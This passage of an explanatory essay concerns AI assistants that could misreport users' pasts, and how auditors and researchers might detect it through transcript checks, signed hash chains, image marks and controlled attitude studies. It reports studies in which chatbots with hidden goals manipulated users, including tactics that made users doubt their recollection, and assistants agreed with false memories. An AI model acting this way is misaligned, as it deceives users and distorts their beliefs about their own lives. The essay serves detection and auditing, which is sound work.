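At the end of their experiment, Bücken and colleagues told everyone that one of the five events was false. Most people identified it (69% of the trained group and 62% of the others), but the rest picked an event they had confirmed eight days earlier.

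People who picked a real event were about as confident as those who chose correctly (5.2 versus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 8). They had to choose one event, so they might not have doubted it otherwise, but the result shows how easily a general warning can lead people to suspect a real memory instead of the planted one.

Warnings can cause a related problem that psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In an earlier experiment that Bücken and colleagues describe, people who had received no misinformation answered fewer questions correctly after being warned about it. General education about memory seems safer, since neither Oeberst's methods nor the Belgian training clearly caused people to lose real memories.

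Even a small loss of real memories would matter, because most memories are real. Suppose a method makes people give up 57% of planted memories, which is roughly what happened under heavy suggestion, and 5% of real ones. If 100 out of 1,000 memories are planted, people will give up 57 planted memories and 45 real ones.

Someone could also use the same questions to make a person doubt a real event. A company could reply to a user's complaint by asking whether she might be remembering something she read, and by explaining that memory is unreliable. Each remark would be true in general, but together they could amount to gaslighting. Oeberst and colleagues asked about all four events, real and false, so the questions gave people no hint about which to reject. A questioner who asked only about memories inconvenient to them would remove that protection.

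### Checking what an AI system writes

It may be easier to stop a false detail from taking hold than to remove it later. In their experiment with an AI-generated police report, Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards on the 432 participants: actively reviewing the report for errors and watching footage of the incident from an officer's body camera. Some of the harm remained, and the researchers call both safeguards largely effective in the journal article but the protection partial in the conference abstract. The false details did the most harm among people who identified strongly with the police.

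Looking for errors works only if people still remember enough to notice them. These participants had read an accurate summary a day earlier, whereas a user may read an assistant's account of a conversation from last year. Footage has limits too. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) studied how false information from an officer affects memory for body-camera footage. According to Discover, false police reports and personal biases can lead people to remember things the footage never showed. A recording is most useful when people can go back and check it for the disputed detail.

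How an assistant asks questions may also matter. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and asked them to write a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used the default version, while others used one with instructions based on a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, everyone answered questions about the video.

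In the guided group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the robbery matched their actual recall more closely. In the default group, people who thought they understood the event well were more likely to trust what GPT wrote, and the group as a whole judged the intruder more harshly. Some default users asked GPT for details they might have missed, which invites guesses. The experiment was very small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether even the guided version was better than writing unaided.

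### Who objects to a false report

*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019) tested whether people who enjoy thinking hard or care about being consistent are better protected than others. The researchers secretly reversed three of each participant's survey answers about politics, then asked the 118 participants to explain some of their answers, including the reversed ones. Participants corrected 58.4% of the reversals.

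A week earlier, the researchers had measured participants' political awareness, their preference for consistency and how much they enjoyed thinking hard. They had also asked how central each opinion was to participants and how committed they were to it. None of these measures predicted who would object. Only the extremity of the original answer did, perhaps partly because reversing an extreme answer moves it further, which makes the change easier to see.

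Similarly, in the Belgian experiment, people who were less sure at the start that the false event hadn't happened were more likely to report it later with added details, although the event may really have happened to some of them. Bernstein and Loftus also describe mixed results from personality and suggestibility tests. Intelligent, careful people therefore have little reason to feel immune, and should be most cautious about the parts of their past they were already unsure of.

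### Keeping evidence outside the conversation

Ana could protect herself by writing down what she remembers before she asks an assistant why she hesitated over the promotion. She can also note how sure she is of each part and whether she remembers it directly or heard it from someone. If the assistant's account differs, she can see what it added. Without the notes, she might soon be unable to tell which version was originally hers.

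A note Ana writes today shows only what she believes today, so it can't prove what happened last spring. Dated records from the time, such as a diary, are much better evidence, as long as the assistant can't edit them. It would be worth writing down her reasons for major decisions, because the reasons are harder to check later than the decisions themselves.

Witnesses can also help, as long as Ana asks them an open question before repeating the assistant's version. "What did I say about the promotion?" is better than "Do you remember that I wanted it?" Pérez-Mata and Diges warn that an interviewer who gives several people the same misleading detail can create a false consensus. If Ana's sister had asked the same assistant, she would not be an independent witness.

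When there is no record and nobody to ask, Ana can leave out the disputed memory and consider whether she would still want the promotion for the reasons she has now. If her answer depends entirely on that memory, she has good reason to put off any decision that would be hard to reverse.

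## Detecting a system that misreports its users' past

If an assistant tells Ana that she used to want a promotion, she can check the claim, but only if she thinks to doubt it. Even if she finds that it's false, she can't tell whether the mistake was an accident or whether the assistant tells thousands of people the same thing. Developers, auditors and regulators could find out by examining what it tells many users, though this may mean handling information that users would rather keep private.

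### Comparing claims with the transcript

The most direct method is to check an assistant's statements against what users originally wrote. An auditor takes a sample of replies and lists every claim in them about the user's past, including claims implied by questions. For example, "Did your family support you when you resigned on principle?" implies both that the user resigned and that she did so on principle. The auditor then searches the original conversations and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the record.

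*HaluMem* applies a similar procedure to the notes that memory systems keep. It annotates about 15,000 facts that a system should store from long, constructed conversations, and compares them with what the system did store. In one example, an assistant wrongly recalled that the user's friends Linda and Mark had supported her. The user replied by mentioning Linda and Joseph, but the system still recorded Mark, so the assistant's mistake became part of the system's record of her past.

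An auditor who looked only at the stored notes would miss this error. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants use memories inappropriately, takes the stored memories as given, so by its standard an assistant that faithfully repeated the note about Mark would have done nothing wrong.

An auditor can learn more from the direction of the errors than from their number. Suppose an auditor finds 50 false claims about whether users had wanted something the company sells, and 40 of them exaggerate the user's interest. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, at least 40 would favour the company in only about one such audit in 84,000. That would be strong evidence of bias but not of intent, since an assistant trained to please people might exaggerate everybody's enthusiasm. To test for this, the auditor could check whether the assistant also exaggerates interest in products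 the company doesn't sell.

Transcript checks can't settle claims about events that the record doesn't cover. Old chats couldn't show whether S17 had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck, though an auditor could still object that the deadbot had no basis for the story. The checks also miss the selective use of true claims. If a financial adviser mentions only the purchases a user regretted, every claim it makes will pass.

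Auditors would need software to check millions of replies, and the software makes mistakes too. *AgentMemBench* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, used the same model to write answers and to judge whether they were faithful to the evidence. The researchers warn that this probably made the judge lenient, and they use its scores only to rank the systems.

This method intrudes heavily on users' privacy, because someone or something has to read both the new replies and the old conversations. The check could run on the user's device and send the auditor only a count of contradicted claims. But the auditor would then have to trust the count, and couldn't investigate a suspicious case without asking the user for the conversation.

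### Records that the user can verify

A transcript check assumes that the transcript is genuine. If a company had changed Ana's old message from "turn down" to "accept", the assistant's false claim would match the record. Ana could expose the change if she had kept her own copy and could prove that she hadn't altered it. Hashes and digital signatures make this possible:

1. When a conversation ends, software on Ana's phone computes a hash of the transcript, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing even one word produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.
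2. The software combines each new transcript with the previous hash before computing the next one, which links the conversations in a chain.
3. The company checks the latest hash against its own record and signs it with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it.
4. Ana stores the transcripts, the latest hash and the signature somewhere the company can't edit.
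5. If she later doubts the company's version, her software computes the hashes again from that version and compares the result with the one she saved.

If *H* stands for the hash function, the chain for three conversations looks like this:

h₁ = H(transcript 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, transcript 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, transcript 3)

Altering the first transcript changes h₁, which changes h₂ and h₃, so Ana can detect a change anywhere in the three conversations by checking only h₃. The company's signature protects her against the accusation that she invented her version.

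Ana has to keep at least the last hash and signature outside the company's control. Otherwise the company could rewrite the transcript, recompute the chain and sign it again. She should also keep the transcripts, because she can use a hash to detect a change but not to recover the original text.

None of this shows that an entry was true when someone made it. If an assistant's note misstated what Ana had written and the company signed that note, the signature would prove only that the note hadn't changed since. A signed transcript is better evidence, but it proves only what she typed, not that she meant it. The chain also can't reveal a conversation that nobody added to it.

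An assistant can misdescribe a record without altering it. The signatures then help only if someone looks up the original. Dorri and Zwick expect unequal records to do the most harm to people who have little confidence in their memory, are uncomfortable with technology or are going through a difficult time. These people may also be the least likely to verify a hash. Software that automatically displayed the original message beside any claim about it would help them more than a signature they had to check themselves.

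Signed records also make it harder to deny having said something. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard list of privacy threats that includes this loss of deniability. A signature that prevents a company from disowning its messages could also help an abusive partner or a court prove what Ana had confided to a chatbot. She could reduce the risk by encrypting her copy and giving an outside witness only the hash. Someone could still guess a short message and check whether its hash matched, so the software should add random characters to each entry before hashing it.

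### Marks on generated pictures

Some cameras and image generators attach a signed history to each picture file, listing the tool that made it and sometimes the edits. Other generators hide a faint pattern in the pixels that a detector can find later. An auditor could look for both kinds of mark in the pictures an assistant shows as part of a user's past, and check whether the assistant presented any generated ones as genuine photographs.

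Such a scan would catch an assistant that added a generated picture of a birthday party to someone's album without saying so. It could also help Tom, who forgot that he had made the picture of himself beside a bottle of rum. But a screenshot usually removes the attached history, and heavy editing can destroy the hidden pattern. Some generators add no mark, so an unmarked picture isn't necessarily real. A scan also wouldn't expose a false story told about a genuine photograph.

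Knowing that a picture is generated doesn't necessarily prevent a false memory, because the viewer may remember the scene after forgetting the label. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the edited photographs produced false memories even though they carried an AI label.

A label can still help if it stops someone from believing the event happened, so it should appear every time they open the picture, not only when they first receive it.

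A detailed history of a picture can expose private information, such as where someone took it, which device they used and who edited it. A hidden mark could also identify the account that generated the picture. For auditors looking for false memories, it would be enough to record that a tool generated or altered the picture and what it changed.

### Finding a shift that no user can see

An assistant could change people's attitudes through selective reminders or leading questions without saying anything an auditor would mark as false. To detect this, researchers could ask volunteers about their attitudes, randomly give half of them the ordinary assistant and half a comparison version, and ask again some weeks later. They would compare the average change in the two groups. The comparison group is needed because attitudes also change for other reasons.

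Suppose researchers want to detect a shift of 4.6 mm on a 100 mm scale, which is how much difference a false survey answer still made after a week in the first Swedish tablet experiment. They assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 mm. This is realistic, since *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports standard deviations of 25.0 and 22.6 for changes in belief on a similar scale. They use the usual 5% two-sided threshold for statistical significance and want an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

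2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 4.6² ≈ 463

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

No individual could notice an extra shift of 4.6 mm in herself, because the standard deviation is 25 mm and about 95% of people would move by up to 49 mm in either direction without any influence from the assistant. With 463 people in each group, these ordinary changes mostly cancel out, and the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.6 mm.

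The calculation assumes that the assistant affects everyone equally. If it misreports the past of only some users, the average shift is smaller and the researchers need far more people:

| Share of users whose attitudes shift by 4.6 mm | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 mm | 463 |
| 50% | 2.3 mm | about 1,850 |
| 10% | 0.46 mm | about 46,300 |
| 1% | 0.046 mm | about 4.6 million |

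A company with hundreds of millions of users could run most of these tests, but few outside groups could. Even a large test can miss the problem if the assistant pushes some people towards an opinion and others away from it, because the average may not change. Researchers also have to ask about the right subject. The Swedish team knew which answers it had falsified, but an auditor wouldn't know whether to ask about promotions, religion or drinking.

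Measuring attitudes can be less intrusive than reading conversations, since volunteers answer a fixed set of questions and researchers need to publish only averages. But answers about politics or religion are sensitive, and researchers can't simply collect them anonymously because they have to link each person's two sets of answers.

### What users would have wanted otherwise

A comparison group is supposed to show what people would have wanted without the system's influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in systems that choose which posts or videos to show. They proposed estimating induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want caused by the system's choices, before a company releases the system. The estimates come from a model trained on what users had previously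 seen and chosen.

To measure a shift, they take the items a user chose and compare their value to her now with the value they would have had under some baseline set of preferences:

shift = sum of (value under current preferences − value under baseline preferences)

Suppose a woman has used an app for months and now values an angry political video at 8, but would have valued it at 2 if she had never used the app. That video adds the difference, 6, to the total. She may be satisfied with her feed, so measuring only her current satisfaction would miss the change.

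One baseline is what she wanted at the start. But this treats every change as suspicious, even one that came from learning something true, and a system designed to minimise change would act to keep her tastes from developing. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with a version of herself who had access to all the content and could process it without the system's help. Since nobody can observe that person, they use what she would want after seeing a random selection. A random feed removes the system's choices, but it isn't neutral because it still depends on what people have uploaded. A user might lose interest in a subject because the random videos about it were bad.

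Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, in a simulation set up so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' changed preferences but −0.08 by their original ones. When the researchers also rewarded the system for choices that suited both baselines, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The researchers acknowledge that real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Those beliefs can include false ones about their own past.

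A better baseline than an assistant with its memory turned off would be the same assistant with software that corrected its claims about the past. Turning the memory off would remove accurate reminders along with false ones and make the assistant less useful. If Ana really had wanted the promotion and forgotten, both the ordinary and the corrected assistant could remind her, and any resulting change in her attitude wouldn't count against the ordinary one.

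A badly chosen baseline can also hide an effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with cards that people read on a screen. In one part of the study, the chatbot promoted a fictitious health supplement. The cards were also one-sided, consisting of reviews supposedly from a focus group. Among people who weren't already leaning towards the alternative, 50% of those who talked to the chatbot became much more favourable to the supplement, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The chatbot was less persuasive than the reviews, but it may still have influenced people.

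### What existing evaluations test

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy, a chatbot with a hidden goal was more persuasive than the cards, even though the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. Among people who initially disagreed with the side it promoted, 46% of those who talked to the chatbot switched, compared with 31% of those who read the cards.

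The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. One was making users doubt their perception, which included questioning their "recollection of events". At least one of the eight tactics appeared in 8.8% of the chatbot's replies when it had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when the researchers told it to use them. Appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common. The automated judge that counted the tactics correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. The study measured beliefs about policies, investments and supplements, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs about their own past.

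Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. The distortions concerned other people's thoughts, the future, facts about the world, and users' ideas of themselves. The figures don't show how often false accounts of someone's past occur, because such accounts could fall under more than one of these categories.

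To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately and read only summaries of groups of similar ones, so their method is unsuitable for finding false claims about earlier conversations. If Claude told a user that she had praised her boss in March, an auditor would need the March conversation to check. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying several conversations with the same person, which would require much more access to that person's life.

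They also found that user ratings are a poor way to detect distortion. A person who accepts a flattering account of her past has no reason to complain about it. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

An independent study, *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), tested for something closer to gaslighting, in which an AI counsellor distorts or dismisses a client's experience. The researchers could make most of the eight models do this almost every time. However, they used simulated clients and kept revising the conversations to make the counsellor fail, so the results don't show how often this happens to real people. Simulated clients also have no memories that a counsellor could change.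 Other research on "gaslighting" reverses the roles. For example, *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether users can talk models out of correct answers.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, come closest to testing claims about a user's own past. They took long conversations, invented plausible but false versions of things the user had said or done, and wrote 200 questions to test whether an assistant would agree with the false versions. Scores range from 0, for an assistant that always agreed, to 100, for one that always resisted. They tested each model without stored memories and then with four memory systems.

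| Model | Without stored memories | With stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2–26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0–17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7–26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5–25.8 |

Access to the user's real history generally made the assistants more likely to agree with a false version of it. Hu and colleagues found that the models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question. A true memory that resembled the false one may have seemed to confirm it. The models tested are older, and newer ones may do better. The test measures whether an assistant accepts a false memory that the user suggests, not whether it introduces one itself.

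None of these evaluations measured whether an assistant misreported a user's past to change what the user wanted. Researchers could begin with *HaluMem*'s constructed conversations, which already have an answer key. They could give an assistant a hidden goal, such as selling a course for new managers, and ask it what the user had said about her career. If the assistant's errors favoured the course more often with the goal than without it, the researchers would have evidence of a bias. This test would not require deceiving anyone or reading a real person's messages.

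Researchers would need real volunteers to find out whether people believed the errors and changed their attitudes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment in which chatbots had undisclosed incentives, offers a partial model. Its participants consented beforehand and had the hidden incentive explained to them at the end. A study of false pasts should also follow up with participants later to check whether any false memories remain.
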